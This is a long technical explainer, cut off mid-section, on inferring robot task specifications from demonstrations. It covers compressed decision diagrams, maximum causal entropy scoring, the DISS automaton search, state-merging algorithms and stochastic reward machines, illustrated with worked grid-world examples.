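On the two-by-two grid, each of the two steps has one action bit and three coins, so the full binary tree has eight levels and 255 internal nodes. After compression, five remain: one for the first move, three for the coins that determine whether the wind blows after "right", and one for the second move. "Down" on the first move leads straight to the 0 leaf, and the coins in the second step disappear because they can't affect success.

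Removing nodes would change the values unless the observer corrected for it. If both options at a decision have the same value $\alpha$, their softened maximum is $\ln(e^\alpha + e^\alpha) = \alpha + \ln 2$. The observer must therefore add $\ln 2$ for every action bit that the graph skips. Skipped coins need no correction, because the average of two equal values is that same value. On the grid, the 0 leaf reached after landing on red has value 0, and adding $\ln 2$ for the skipped second move gives the correct value of 0.69.

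Without the correction, and with the coefficient adjusted to keep the success rate at 70%, the agent would go right 89% of the time instead of 86%. Vazquez-Chanlatte reports that omitting the correction made no qualitative difference in his later experiments, so a simpler program may be able to leave it out.

In practice, the observer writes the environment's transitions and the monitor as small functions of bits, converts each function into a BDD, and combines the BDDs step by step. Every intermediate graph is already compressed, so the observer doesn't have to build the full tree first.

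### Finding the coins behind a demonstration

A demonstration records actions and states, but the BDD takes actions and coin flips as input. For each step, the observer therefore has to find coin flips that would have produced the recorded state. The observer can do this with a SAT solver, a program that looks for values of yes-or-no variables that make a formula true. If the agent chose "right" and landed on red, all three coins must have been zero. If it landed on the plain tile, the solver can return any of the other seven combinations, since they all lead to the same state.

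These problems are usually easy, but in the worst case the solver has to try all $2^k$ combinations of $k$ coins at each step. One answer can often be reused for many steps because the wind works the same way across the grid. The observer can then follow the demonstration through the graph and multiply the probabilities of the agent's choices.

### How large the diagram can get

Let $T$ be the number of steps, $k$ the number of coins per step, and $|A|$, $|S|$ and $|U|$ the numbers of actions, environment states and monitor states. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia prove that the size of the BDD is at most

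$$T\,(\log_2|A| + k) \cdot 2^k\,|A|\,|S|\,|U|$$

The first part is the total number of bits. The rest limits how many situations the diagram must distinguish at each bit. A situation consists of the agent's position, the state of the monitor, and the part of the current action and coin flips that the diagram has already read. Doubling the number of steps therefore at most doubles the bound, whereas it squares the number of leaves in the full tree.

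The guarantee weakens as the monitor gets larger. If the number of monitor states grows exponentially with the length of the trace, as in the earlier task of repeating a sequence of colours, the bound grows exponentially too. The bound holds for the smallest monitor even if the observer has not found it.

Changing the order of a BDD's inputs can often shrink the diagram, but here the order has to follow time, with each action before the coins that determine its result. Otherwise the modelled agent would see the wind before choosing its move.

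### Six demonstrations with one failure

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia tested the method on an eight-by-eight grid where the agent slips to the left with probability 1/32. The task was again to recharge, avoid lava and follow the drying rule, all within ten steps. They provided six unlabelled demonstrations. In one, the agent kept slipping left and ran out of time to dry off. For each candidate specification, they matched the modelled agent's success rate to the share of demonstrations that satisfied it.

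| Specification | Nodes in the BDD | Time to build | Log-likelihood relative to random behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything counts as success | 1 | 0.48 s | 0 |
| Avoid lava | 1,797 | 1.5 s | −22 |
| Recharge | 1,628 | 1.2 s | 5 |
| Do not recharge while wet | 850 | 1.6 s | −10 |
| Avoid lava and recharge | 523 | 1.9 s | 4 |
| Avoid lava and do not recharge while wet | 1,913 | 1.5 s | −2 |
| Recharge, but not while wet | 1,842 | 2 s | 15 |
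| All three (the true task) | 577 | 1.6 s | 27 |

The true task ranked first despite the failed demonstration. Its lead of 12 nats over the runner-up corresponds to odds of roughly 160,000 to one, before applying any prior.

"Avoid lava" scored far below random behaviour, although the agent apparently stayed out of the lava in all six demonstrations. The short formula could never produce this result, because it gives a positive score to any candidate that every demonstration satisfies and random behaviour sometimes violates. A likely reason is that an agent that aimed only to avoid lava, and almost always succeeded, would keep well away from tiles where it could slip into the lava. The demonstrators did not keep well away from these tiles, because they were also trying to reach a destination.

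The same effect partly protects the causal model against specifications that are too narrow. Vazquez-Chanlatte explains that removing traces from a specification raises the score by making the agent's recorded moves look like the only good ones, but can also lower it by making those moves look riskier. The experiment does not test how well this protection works, because every candidate was built from parts of the true task and none was stricter than the task itself.

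The compression worked much better than the theory guarantees. For the true task, with its five-state monitor and five coins per step, the bound is about 2.9 million nodes, but the BDD had 577. The table for the explicit product of environment, monitor and time needs 12,800 entries. Combining requirements can also make the diagram smaller. The diagrams for "avoid lava" and "recharge" have more than 1,600 nodes each, but the diagram for their combination has 523, probably because it needs no more nodes once the agent has touched lava.

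### One failed demonstration

The two models differ most clearly on the failed walk in the wind that opens Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia's paper. They used this walk as the only demonstration, with traces of 15 steps and a slip probability of 1/32. The observed success rate was zero, so they set the target rate to 0.9 by hand. Under the causal model, the walk was more than three times as probable given the true task as given "avoid lava", "recharge" or random behaviour. This is moderate evidence, but it comes from a single trace in which the agent never achieved its goal.

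The short formula gave relative log-likelihoods of −2.83 for "avoid lava", −3.16 for "recharge" and −3.17 for the true task. All three tasks explain the walk worse than random behaviour does, and the true task comes last. (These figures fit the formula only as base-2 logarithms, since the natural logarithm for a failure can't be below $\ln 0.1 = -2.30$.) Any trace that failed all three tasks would have produced the same ranking, because a failure multiplies the probability by $(1-p)/(1-q)$. With $p$ fixed at 0.9, this factor is smallest for the task that random actions are least likely to achieve. The true task includes the requirements of the others, so it can never be easier than them.

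### Beyond small grids

A reviewer of the 2018 paper encouraged Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues to try more complex problems. *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations* (2022) still used the same stochastic grid world as *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*. The bound on the BDD's size grows in proportion to the number of states. An eight-by-eight grid has 64 states, while a robot arm with seven joints and ten positions per joint would have ten million.

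Both methods also assume that the observer knows the transition model. An error in the model changes the modelled agent's choices and can make a demonstration impossible under the model. If the observer's model has no wind, the SAT solver will find no coins that take an agent from "right" to the red tile, and the trace will have probability zero under every specification.

The method also requires traces of a fixed length. To handle episodes of varying length, the environment can include an extra state that means "the episode is over", which the agent enters with some probability at each step. If that probability is 0.1, a horizon of 44 steps covers 99% of episodes. The method still cannot handle tasks that never end or continuous movement.

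According to Vazquez-Chanlatte, researchers later used the BDD encoding to check properties of Markov chains over a finite number of steps, and it noticeably outperformed leading tools on several standard benchmarks. He has also extended the planner to games with an opponent by adding nodes that take the minimum value. Both extensions still need an exact model and a BDD that stays small.

For larger problems, Vazquez-Chanlatte suggests replacing the exact planner with an approximate one, such as a neural network or Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates values by sampling possible futures. He leaves this to future work. A network learning by trial and error gets no reward until it succeeds, which could take a very long time if random behaviour completes the task only once in a million attempts. It might help to train the network on many tasks at once and treat a failed attempt at one task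 as a success at another. Small errors in the policy would also add up in the score. The six demonstrations contain 60 choices, so if an approximate planner underestimated the probability of each by 10% for the true task but not for the others, the true task's log-likelihood would fall by 6.3, more than half of its lead.

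## Searching for the best specification

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia scored eight candidates they had written themselves. An observer who doesn't know the task also has to find the candidates, and there are far too many to score them all. A five-state automaton that reads four colours has 20 transitions, each with five possible targets, and 32 possible sets of accepting states, which gives about $3 \times 10^{15}$ combinations. Many of them describe the same task, but even if only one in a thousand were distinct, scoring them at 1.6 seconds each would take about 155,000 years. The observer also can't know in advance whether the true task needs more than five states.

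In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer can start from any weights and keep adjusting them in the direction that improves the fit. Automata and formulas have no such gradient, because they change in discrete steps. For example, replacing "brown" with "blue" in the drying rule gives a different task, and there are no intermediate tasks between the two. The observer therefore needs another way to decide which candidate to score next. This choice matters because each score can require a new planning computation.

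### Evolving formulas

*Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) uses genetic programming to search for specifications. The program keeps a population of 100 temporal-logic formulas and produces new ones by swapping parts between formulas and making random changes. After 50 generations, it returns every formula that no other formula beats on both fit and length.

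They measure fit with a *violation cost*, the smallest number of time steps one would have to delete from a trace to make it satisfy the formula, with later steps counting for less. A robot that touches lava once gets a lower cost for "never touch lava" than one that stays there, although both break the rule. They then subtract the cost of random behaviour, so that a formula that is always true gets no credit.

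This objective has two versions. The state-based version applies the cost to the states the demonstrator visited. The action-based version calculates the expected cost of continuing to choose among the actions the demonstrator chose in each situation. The two can give different results when good actions often fail.

Kasenberg and Scheutz describe a world with a good state and a bad state. The action "try" leads to the good state with probability 0.01 and otherwise to the bad one, while "notry" always leads to the bad state. An agent that always tries has a 74% chance of never succeeding in 30 attempts, so its failures barely distinguish it from an agent that never tries. Its actions are much more informative, since an agent choosing at random would pick "try" 30 times in a row with a probability of about one in a billion.

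The demonstrations were three ten-step traces from an agent whose goal was to always be in the good state. In 18 of 20 runs, the state-based search returned only a formula that no behaviour can satisfy. This formula was as short as the correct one and had almost the same score. The action-based search found the correct formula in all 20 runs.

Their second test used a cleaning robot in a deterministic environment. The demonstrations came from a formula that required vacuuming until the room was clean, but both versions returned "the room is always clean" in every run instead. A robot that starts in a dirty room can't satisfy this formula, but it can keep the violation short by cleaning as fast as possible. The original formula leads to the same behaviour. Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that the shorter formula may be the better description.

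Random changes to a formula's symbols can also waste effort by producing equivalent formulas. Several runs in the cleaning world returned both "it is always true that the room will eventually be clean" and a longer formula with the same meaning. The two formulas' scores differed by only 0.0003, presumably because of rounding. With the action-based objective, a run took about six minutes in the two-state world and nine hours in the cleaning world, which has only 77 states. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that inverse reinforcement learning would probably find suitable rewards faster in both worlds.

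### Templates without a transition model

Shah, Kamath and colleagues, in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2018), made the search easier by considering only formulas that state which conditions must always hold, which subtasks the agent must complete, and which subtasks must come before others. A formula for setting a dinner table might require a plate and a bowl, with the plate placed first. The observer knows the possible conditions and subtasks and only has to work out which requirements belong to the task.

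The program explores these formulas using Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk designed to visit each formula in proportion to its posterior probability. It takes 10,000 samples and keeps the resulting distribution, so the observer can see which alternatives remain plausible.

Computing the likelihood requires no planning. Each additional requirement doubles the probability of a demonstration that satisfies the whole formula. If five demonstrations all satisfy two formulas, one with seven requirements and one with ten, their likelihood is $(2^3)^5 = 32{,}768$ times higher under the stricter formula. This is an instance of the *size principle*, which *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) describes as giving a restrictive hypothesis a higher likelihood than a looser one when the data fit both. One demonstration that violates a formula cancels the support of four that satisfy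 it.

For demonstrations that all succeed, this rule is the same as the short formula with two success rates, except that it assumes random behaviour meets each requirement half the time. That is reasonable for a requirement on the order of two subtasks if nothing favours either order. But a requirement to avoid a single lava tile in a far corner gets the same factor of two, even though a random agent would almost always meet it. Shah and colleagues chose this rule because they assumed the observer knows neither the dynamics nor how the demonstrator acts. The method therefore works without a transition model, but it treats an unlucky failure as evidence against the true task, as the short formula does.

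They tested the method on a simulated agent that had to visit some places and avoid others, and on people setting a real dinner table. In both, they reported more than 90% similarity between the inferred and true formulas. Similarity here is the number of requirements the formulas share divided by the number that appear in either, so a formula with all ten correct requirements and one extra would score 91%. In *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2021) extended the method to examples labelled unacceptable and applied it to combat flying exercises, where its assessments agreed well with those of an expert acting as commander.

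### Skipping candidates by set inclusion

Under the short formula, a narrower specification never scores lower than a broader one that accepts the same demonstrations. In 2018, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used this to discard many broader specifications without calculating their random success rates, which is the slow part of computing a score.

The algorithm arranges the candidate specifications in a lattice, a graph that records which specifications imply which others. The search begins with the specification that accepts nothing and moves towards broader ones. For each candidate, it counts how many demonstrations succeed, which takes little computation. If a narrower neighbour accepts the same number of demonstrations, the search skips the candidate. Otherwise, it calculates the random success rate and keeps the best score so far.

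The number of slow calculations the search can skip depends on the shape of the lattice. If the candidates formed a single chain from narrowest to broadest, five demonstrations would require at most six of these calculations, one for each possible number of successes from zero to five. If no candidate implied any other, the search could skip almost none.

In their experiment, the robot already had rules to recharge and avoid lava, and had to learn one more from five demonstrations. A small grammar generated 930 candidate rules, including odd ones such as "be wet before entering lava". The search calculated 172 random success rates, took about 95 seconds, and returned exactly the rule "do not recharge while wet". Computing the implications with a SAT solver can be slow, but the observer can reuse them on a new map because they don't depend on the dynamics.

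The shortcut works only with the short formula, because a narrower specification can score lower under maximum causal entropy. The lattice also requires a list of candidates, so it does not work for an infinite class such as all DFAs.

### Using surprise to choose the next automaton

*Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, or DISS, can search such a class with the causal model. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues reduce the problem to finding a small automaton that agrees with labelled examples, which existing software can do. Since the demonstrations have no labels, the algorithm generates its own labelled examples.

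In the main example, wind blows an agent into water. The agent then visits a drying tile and heads for a recharge tile, although it could have taken a more direct route to one. This detour would be surprising if the agent's task were only to recharge and avoid lava. It would make more sense if the task counted the direct route as a failure.

The algorithm turns this reasoning into a loop:

1. List the 20 smallest DFAs that agree with the labelled examples collected so far, and pick one at random, favouring small ones. At the start there are no examples.
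2. Use a maximum causal entropy planner to find how an agent with this task would behave.
3. Find a point where the demonstrations are surprising.
4. Imagine a path that leaves the demonstrations there, and reverse its label. If it currently counts as a success, label it a failure, and vice versa.
5. Add this path to the examples and fit a new DFA.
6. Plan for the new DFA, compare it with the old one, and accept or reject it. Then go back to step 3.

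In the example, the first DFA might be "recharge and avoid lava". The planner often sends the agent straight from the water to a recharge tile, so the algorithm labels that path a failure. The DFA with the drying rule is one of the smallest that agree with this label and still require recharging and avoiding lava.

A single label may lead to the wrong automaton, such as one that forbids water altogether. If that were the task, the agent would already have failed when it landed in the water, so its purposeful route from there would be surprising. The algorithm can then add a hypothetical continuation of the walk to a recharge tile and label the extended path a success.

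### Finding the surprising point

The *surprise* of a demonstration is the negative logarithm of its probability. It isn't a smooth function of the automaton, but the demonstrations pass through only a few decisions and chance events. At each of these points, DISS combines the value of all the paths that leave the demonstrations there into one number, $V_k$. The surprise depends smoothly on these numbers, so it has a gradient:

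$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial V_k} = \sum_{(i,j)} \#_{(i,j)}\,\big(p_{ik} - p_{jk}\big)$$

The sum is over the recorded choices. Each choice takes the agent from point $i$ to point $j$, and $\#_{(i,j)}$ is the number of times it occurs. The term $p_{ik}$ is the probability that the modelled agent, starting at $i$, would follow the demonstrations as far as $k$ and diverge from them at $k$.

Suppose the modelled agent takes the detour with probability 0.2 and a more direct route with probability 0.8. Before the choice, the probability of leaving the demonstration at this point is 0.8, and after the agent takes the detour it is zero. This choice therefore contributes +0.8 to the gradient, so making the direct route less valuable would reduce the surprise. If its value fell by 1, the probability of the detour would rise to 0.40 and its surprise would fall from 1.61 to 0.90. For points further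 along the demonstrated path, the same choice contributes a negative amount, because the detour would look better if it led to something more valuable.

DISS chooses a point at random, with a strong preference for steep gradients, and then samples a path from the planner. Paths that the modelled agent is likely to take affect the gradient most, so they are useful to relabel. The formula in the paper has a minus sign that would favour the flattest gradients, but Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues omit it in their slides, which fits the idea behind the method. With the correct sign and the setting used in their experiments, a point whose gradient is steeper by 0.01 is about 150 times as likely to be chosen.

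Reversing one label affects many paths once a small automaton has to fit it, so the new candidate may be worse. DISS decides whether to keep it by *simulated annealing*, a search method that accepts some bad steps to avoid getting stuck. Each candidate has an energy,

$$U(\varphi) = \text{size}(\varphi) + \theta\,h(\varphi)$$

where size is the length of the automaton's description, $h$ is the surprise of the demonstrations and $\theta$ is a weight. The algorithm always accepts a lower energy and accepts an increase of $d$ with probability $e^{-d/T}$. The temperature $T$ falls from 101 to 1 over 100 iterations, so the chance of accepting an increase of 10 falls from 91% at the start to 40% after 90 iterations and 0.005% at the end. Every ten iterations, the search returns to one of the best sets of examples found so far.

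This search can go wrong when different actions have identical effects. If "left" and "down" both leave an agent in the corner of the grid, the algorithm might treat a path that uses one as an alternative to a demonstration that uses the other, and label that path a failure. To prevent this, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues propose treating actions as equivalent until some candidate task gives them different values.

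### Two experiments with one or two demonstrations

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested DISS on an eight-by-eight grid with a slip probability of 1/32 and the full task of recharging, avoiding lava and drying off. In one experiment, the algorithm received two complete demonstrations and could choose any DFA that reads the four colours. In the other, it was given the requirements to recharge and avoid lava, but only one demonstration, which stopped before the agent reached a recharge tile. None of the demonstrations had labels.

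The experiments compared DISS with two baselines. One tried DFAs in order of size. The other was a version of DISS that chose its points at random but still used the sign of the gradient to decide which label to reverse. Both stood in for earlier approaches, which search through formulas rather than DFAs.

DISS found probable DFAs after sampling far fewer candidates than either baseline. With one incomplete demonstration, it needed fewer than six. With two complete demonstrations, the energy fell sharply at about the fifteenth candidate, when DISS found a DFA in which touching lava meant permanent failure. The difference in running time was smaller.

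| Experiment | DISS | DISS with random points | DFAs in order of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two complete demonstrations, any DFA | 542 s | 764 s | 617 s |
| One incomplete demonstration, part of the task known | 353 s | 464 s | 820 s |

Planning for each new DFA took most of the time. DISS often returned to a DFA it had already scored, while the search by size scored more distinct ones. The researchers reported iterations instead of running times, which they thought would unfairly favour DISS.

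In both experiments, the most probable automaton included the rule that the agent must dry off between water and recharging. But the learned automata differed from the true one, mainly in which traces they accepted after a recharge. Once the agent had reached the leftmost recharge tile, the grid's layout and the 15-step limit made it almost impossible for its later actions to affect the result, so many different automata fit the demonstrations equally well. The experiments cover only one task in one grid, so they show that the gradient can help but not how reliably it would help elsewhere.

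### What the prior decides

The energy in DISS corresponds to a posterior probability proportional to $e^{-U}$. The size term acts as a prior that favours automata with short descriptions, and $\theta$ determines how much evidence it takes to overcome this preference. The experiments use $\theta = 1$. Setting $\theta$ to 3 would have the same effect as observing every demonstration three times.

Suppose the drying rule adds 10 to the length of the automaton and reduces the surprise of each demonstration with a detour by 4. With $\theta = 1$, the task with the drying rule has lower energy than the simpler task only after three such demonstrations. With $\theta = 3$, one is enough. With only one or two demonstrations, the task inferred from the same behaviour therefore depends on the choice of $\theta$.

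There is also a limit to how much complexity a demonstration can justify. An automaton that accepts everything predicts random behaviour, so under it 15 choices among four moves have a surprise of $15 \ln 4 \approx 20.8$, not counting chance events, which add the same amount under every task. With $\theta = 1$ and one demonstration of this length, an automaton whose description is more than 20.8 longer than this trivial one's cannot have a lower energy. Two such demonstrations double the limit.

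Description length also depends on the language. One sentence states the earlier task of repeating five colours in order, but its monitor needs thousands of states. A prior over sentences would therefore favour this task much more than a prior over automata would. In the DISS experiments, the researchers also removed plain tiles from the examples and merged repeated colours, to discourage automata that count steps.

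Shah and colleagues use a prior that favours including requirements, whereas DISS favours omitting them. Before any demonstrations, their model includes each possible condition and subtask with probability 0.8, so a requirement is four times as likely to be present as absent. A demonstration that satisfies the requirement doubles these odds to eight to one. DISS would omit the same requirement unless including it made the demonstration sufficiently less surprising.

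Shah and colleagues offer three priors for the order of subtasks. One puts all the subtasks in a single sequence, another allows several independent sequences, and the last allows branching orders. If the order of the fork and the spoon doesn't matter, the first prior still imposes one, however many demonstrations show both orders. The 2018 lattice search did not favour any candidate over another as long as the demonstrator did at least as well as chance on it, so the choice of grammar largely served as the prior.

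More demonstrations can outweigh a preference for simple tasks, but only if the tasks predict different behaviour. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues acknowledge that if two tasks lead to nearly the same policy in a given world, an observer needs a strong prior or other information to tell them apart. If the world contains no lava, for example, even unlimited demonstrations cannot show that the agent would avoid it.

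### Newer searches and the use of labels

Recent methods improve parts of this search, but often use different evidence. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) allows for faulty or incomplete recordings. Its method considers a group of possible traces near each recorded one and looks for the smallest formula that fits at least one trace in every group. This can correct for a sensor that mistakes a brown tile for a red one. It does not account for bad luck, because a robot that the wind blows onto lava really did touch it.

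*Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (2025) does address chance, but starts from complete probabilistic models of systems instead of individual traces. Its method enumerates candidate formulas and looks for a short probabilistic specification that the desired systems satisfy and the undesired ones don't. For example, a specification could require a robot to reach yellow with probability at least 0.9. The specification describes what a system does, which may differ from what an agent in it was trying to do.

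Language models provide another source of formulas, since they can translate written instructions into temporal logic. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) attributes the recent popularity of this kind of translation to advances in these models, and treats learning from examples of behaviour as a separate approach. An observer could use a translated instruction as a candidate, but would still have to work out how well it explains the demonstrations.

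In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, Roy and Huang (2026) instead let the learner ask a teacher about particular traces. The learner keeps every formula up to a certain size that fits the labels so far. It then finds a trace that its current hypothesis and a rival classify differently, and asks whether that trace is acceptable. Either answer eliminates one of the two. In their example, a robot must deliver each object before picking up another. The trace "pick up, pick up, deliver" violates this rule but satisfies a looser one that only requires a delivery at some point after each pickup.

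The learner identified all 36 target formulas with a simulated teacher when it compared every candidate, even when there were 5.1 million. After ten initial traces, it needed an average of 6.2 more labels when it could ask about any sequence of events, and 2.5 when it could ask only about traces possible in the environment. Correct hints in ordinary language reduced the number of labels by up to 16%. The teacher always knew the target and labelled traces correctly, so the experiments do not show how well the method would work with people who make mistakes.

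A label depends only on the task, so the learner needs no planner. It can also query an imagined trace that crosses lava, even if the robot's environment contains no lava. If it can query only traces that are possible in that environment, it identifies the task except for differences that never matter there.

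## Learning automata and reward machines from behaviour

DISS has to plan for every automaton it considers. Several other methods build an automaton, or a reward machine, directly from a record of behaviour, without this step. How much of the goal they can recover depends on what the record contains. It may contain only events, such as "room A, then room B", events and the reward after each one, or the agent's policy after every possible history.

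### Merging states

A learner that sees only events can treat each demonstration as a word and look for an automaton that would generate similar words. The ALERGIA algorithm, which Carrasco and Oncina published in 1994, does this by *state merging*. It learns a probabilistic DFA, the kind of automaton that generates words at random:

1. Arrange the recorded words in a tree, so that words with the same beginning share a branch, and count how many words pass through each node.
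2. Pick two nodes and compare the share of words that stop there and the share that continue with each symbol.
3. If chance could explain the differences, compare the nodes that follow them in the same way.
4. If those match too, merge the two nodes and add their counts together. Then go on to the next pair.

Let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be the numbers of words that reach the two nodes, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ the numbers that then continue with a particular symbol. ALERGIA keeps the nodes apart if

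$$\left|\frac{f_1}{n_1}-\frac{f_2}{n_2}\right| > \sqrt{\tfrac12\ln\tfrac{2}{\alpha}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_1}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_2}}\right)$$

where a smaller $\alpha$ makes merging easier. Suppose 60 words reach one node and 75% of them continue with B, while 40 words reach the other and 40% continue with B. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is 0.39, so the algorithm sees no reason to separate nodes that differ by 0.35. With ten times as many words the threshold falls to 0.12, and the same difference keeps the nodes apart. A small set of demonstrations therefore tends to produce an automaton with too little memory.

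ALERGIA uses no transition model, so the automaton it learns describes the agent and its environment as one system. A state may reflect where the agent is rather than its progress on a task. Suppose a robot wanders aimlessly through four rooms arranged in a ring, in the order A, B, C, D. After A it can enter only B or D, and after B only A or C. With enough data, the algorithm assigns histories that end in A and histories that end in B to different states, even though the robot has no goal.

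### Learning the order of sub-goals

State merging can also take a lot of computing time. Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata*, avoid most of this computation by assuming that only the set of completed steps matters. Their example is a tower with a red and a yellow block at the base and a green one on top. Some people place red first and others yellow, but green always comes last.

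The method has four steps:

1. Find the sub-goals. A demonstration is a series of readings of each block's position. A clustering algorithm looks for positions that occur often, and the method discards those where a block started. Each remaining cluster, with a centre and a radius, is a sub-goal.
2. Turn each demonstration into a word by writing down a sub-goal's symbol the first time the demonstrator achieves it.
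3. Create one automaton state for each set of completed sub-goals that occurs in the words. "Red, yellow" and "yellow, red" then lead to the same state.
4. Count how often the demonstrations take each transition, and divide by the total for all transitions out of the same state.

If 14 of 20 people place the red block first, the automaton gives that transition a probability of 0.7. A robot can then follow the most probable transition from each state, using a separate controller to carry out each step. This doesn't always reproduce the most common demonstration. Suppose 30% of demonstrations follow the order A, B, C, another 30% A, C, B, and 40% B, A, C. The robot starts with A because 60% of demonstrations do, so it can't follow B, A, C, the most common order.

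Merging by completed sub-goals also lets the automaton accept orders that nobody demonstrated. An automaton learned from the words ABCD and BADC allows A and B in either order, and likewise C and D, so it also accepts ABDC and BACD. This helps if the two pairs are independent. But if the task allows D before C only when B came before A, the automaton can't express that restriction. The memory with one bit per colour ignored order in the same way. Since each symbol can appear only once in a word, the method also can't represent a patrol that repeats.

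Baert and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm, and a person demonstrated the tasks in front of the arm's camera. From nine demonstrations of building two stacks of two blocks, the method learned an automaton that allows six orders for placing the blocks. Six is the expected number because four blocks have 24 possible orders, and requiring the bottom block first halves the number for each stack. When the camera couldn't find the yellow block, the robot switched to other sub-goals, replanning twice.

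In simulation, a quadcopter learned to visit three places in order. A two-jointed arm learned four sub-goals from demonstrations that alternated between clockwise and anticlockwise, and reached them with a controller trained by reinforcement learning. Baert and colleagues report these as successes but give no success rates.

The time needed to build the automaton grew in proportion to the number of demonstrations and to the number of sub-goals, which ranged from three to 12. Clustering time grew much faster with the number of demonstrations. Two existing methods were also given the extracted words. One, which uses a SAT solver to find an automaton, ran out of time on tasks with more than three sub-goals. The other, which learns temporal-logic formulas from only successful examples, failed to find the right formula even for simple tasks. The comparison favours the new method because the tasks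 fit its assumption about memory, which the other methods don't make. The new method also requires a person to choose in advance which features could define a sub-goal, such as the coordinates of a single block.

### When frequency is not preference

Baert and colleagues define a demonstrator as preferring one order of sub-goals to another if and only if the automaton gives it a higher probability. Chance can distort the preferences inferred this way. Suppose a demonstrator always tries sub-goal A first, but in 30% of runs something blocks A, so the demonstrator does B and comes back to A later. The automaton gives A first a probability of 0.7 and B first a probability of 0.3, which looks like a moderate preference for A, even though the demonstrator never chose to do B first when A was available.

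The recorded share is a product of choice and luck:

$$\Pr(\text{A first}) = \Pr(\text{tries A first}) \times \Pr(\text{A is available}) = 1 \times 0.7$$

The automaton stores only the product, so different demonstrators can produce the same one.

| Demonstrator | Chance that A is blocked | Recorded shares, A first to B first | Share of A first if nothing blocks A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always tries A first | 30% | 70:30 | 100% |
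| Tries A first 70% of the time | 0% | 70:30 | 70% |
| Always tries A first | 60% | 40:60 | 100% |

In the last row, even the order of preference is wrong, so a robot that copied the most probable transition would start with B. More demonstrations wouldn't correct this, because the recorded shares would settle at 40:60.

An observer with a transition model could correct the error. If the observer knows that A is blocked 30% of the time, dividing the observed share of 0.7 by the 0.7 probability that A is available gives the true share of 100%. A record of attempted actions would also work, as it did in the corridor with unreliable moves. The method of Baert and colleagues has neither, because its demonstrations contain only the states of the world. Their motivating case is a factory where parts for one sub-assembly are sometimes missing, which would often lead people demonstrating the job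 to change the order.

Failed demonstrations cause a different problem, because the algorithm marks the final state of every demonstration as accepting. If one person drops a block and gives up after the first sub-goal, the automaton accepts completing that sub-goal alone. A robot that plans until it reaches an accepting state could then stop after one block, even if every other demonstrator built the whole tower.

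### Learning from observed rewards

A learner that also sees rewards can look for a reward machine that gives the recorded rewards for the recorded events, instead of working out what the agent values from its choices. *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* uses discrete optimisation for a related problem in which the agent can't see the full state of its world. The machine has to divide that problem into parts the agent can solve without further memory.

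Noisy rewards make it harder to infer a reward machine. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) gives the example of an agent that has to find equipment, mine gold or platinum, and take it to market without stepping into a trap. The purity of the ore and the market price vary, so the same sequence of events may bring a reward of 0.95 one time and 1 another. No ordinary reward machine can produce both rewards for the same sequence. If no sequence occurs twice in the data, an ordinary machine can still fit it, but only by adding nodes to encode the noise.

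A *stochastic reward machine* moves between nodes deterministically but outputs a probability distribution instead of a number. To learn one, Corazza and colleagues assume the learner knows a bound $\epsilon$ on the noise. A machine fits the data if every recorded reward lies within $\epsilon$ of the mean the machine gives for that step. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, rewards of 0.95 and 1.08 can share any mean between 0.98 and 1.05. If a different history leads to the same node and the reward there is 1.3, no single mean fits all three rewards. The learner then has to find a machine that separates the two histories, and it uses a constraint solver to find the smallest one.

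Differences between mean rewards must remain detectable despite the noise. If rewards range from 0 to 1 for one outcome and from 0.1 to 0.2 for another, $\epsilon$ is 0.5. The second range lies inside the first, so a machine that gives both outcomes a mean of 0.5 fits every reward, even though the second outcome's true mean is only 0.15.

In the mining task, their algorithm reached the best policy sooner than a method that replays each surprising run 20 times and averages the rewards. A method for ordinary reward machines ran out of time because it kept searching for larger machines. In a crop planting and harvesting task, the averaging method stalled because the same run rarely happened twice. Without noise, all three methods did equally well.

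Corazza and colleagues contrast their machines with the *probabilistic reward machines* of Velasquez and colleagues, which move between nodes at random and apply to rewards with finitely many values. In both kinds of machine, chance affects the reward for a given series of events, whereas in the windy grid it affects which events happen. Neither method needs a model of the environment's transitions, because the agent learns by trial and error, using the reward to judge how each run went.

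Someone who sees only the agent's choices couldn't recover this kind of noise. Corazza and colleagues prove that two stochastic reward machines with the same expected rewards have the same optimal policy, so an agent that maximises its average reward behaves the same way under both.

### Reading memory from the policy

Shehab and colleagues learn a reward machine without seeing rewards. In their main example, an agent patrols four rooms in the order A, B, C, D on a four-by-four grid where moves sometimes slip. The reward machine has four nodes, one for each room that might be next. The agent knows the current node, but the observer knows only the agent's cell and the rooms it has visited.

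The observer therefore describes the policy in terms of the current cell $s$ and the history of events $\sigma$. If $u_I$ is the machine's initial node and $\delta_u^*(u_I,\sigma)$ the node it reaches after reading $\sigma$, then

$$\pi(a \mid s, \sigma) = \pi_{\text{prod}}\big(a \mid s,\, \delta_u^*(u_I, \sigma)\big)$$

where $\pi_{\text{prod}}$ is the agent's own policy, which depends on the cell and the node. Shehab and colleagues call the left side a *prefix tree policy*. If two histories lead to the same node, the right side is the same for both. So if the agent's action probabilities in the same cell differ after two histories, those histories must lead to different nodes.

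We can see how this works by comparing three histories that end in room B.

| Rooms visited so far | Room the agent is due to visit next |
|---|---|
| B | A |
| A, B | C |
| A, B, C, B | D |

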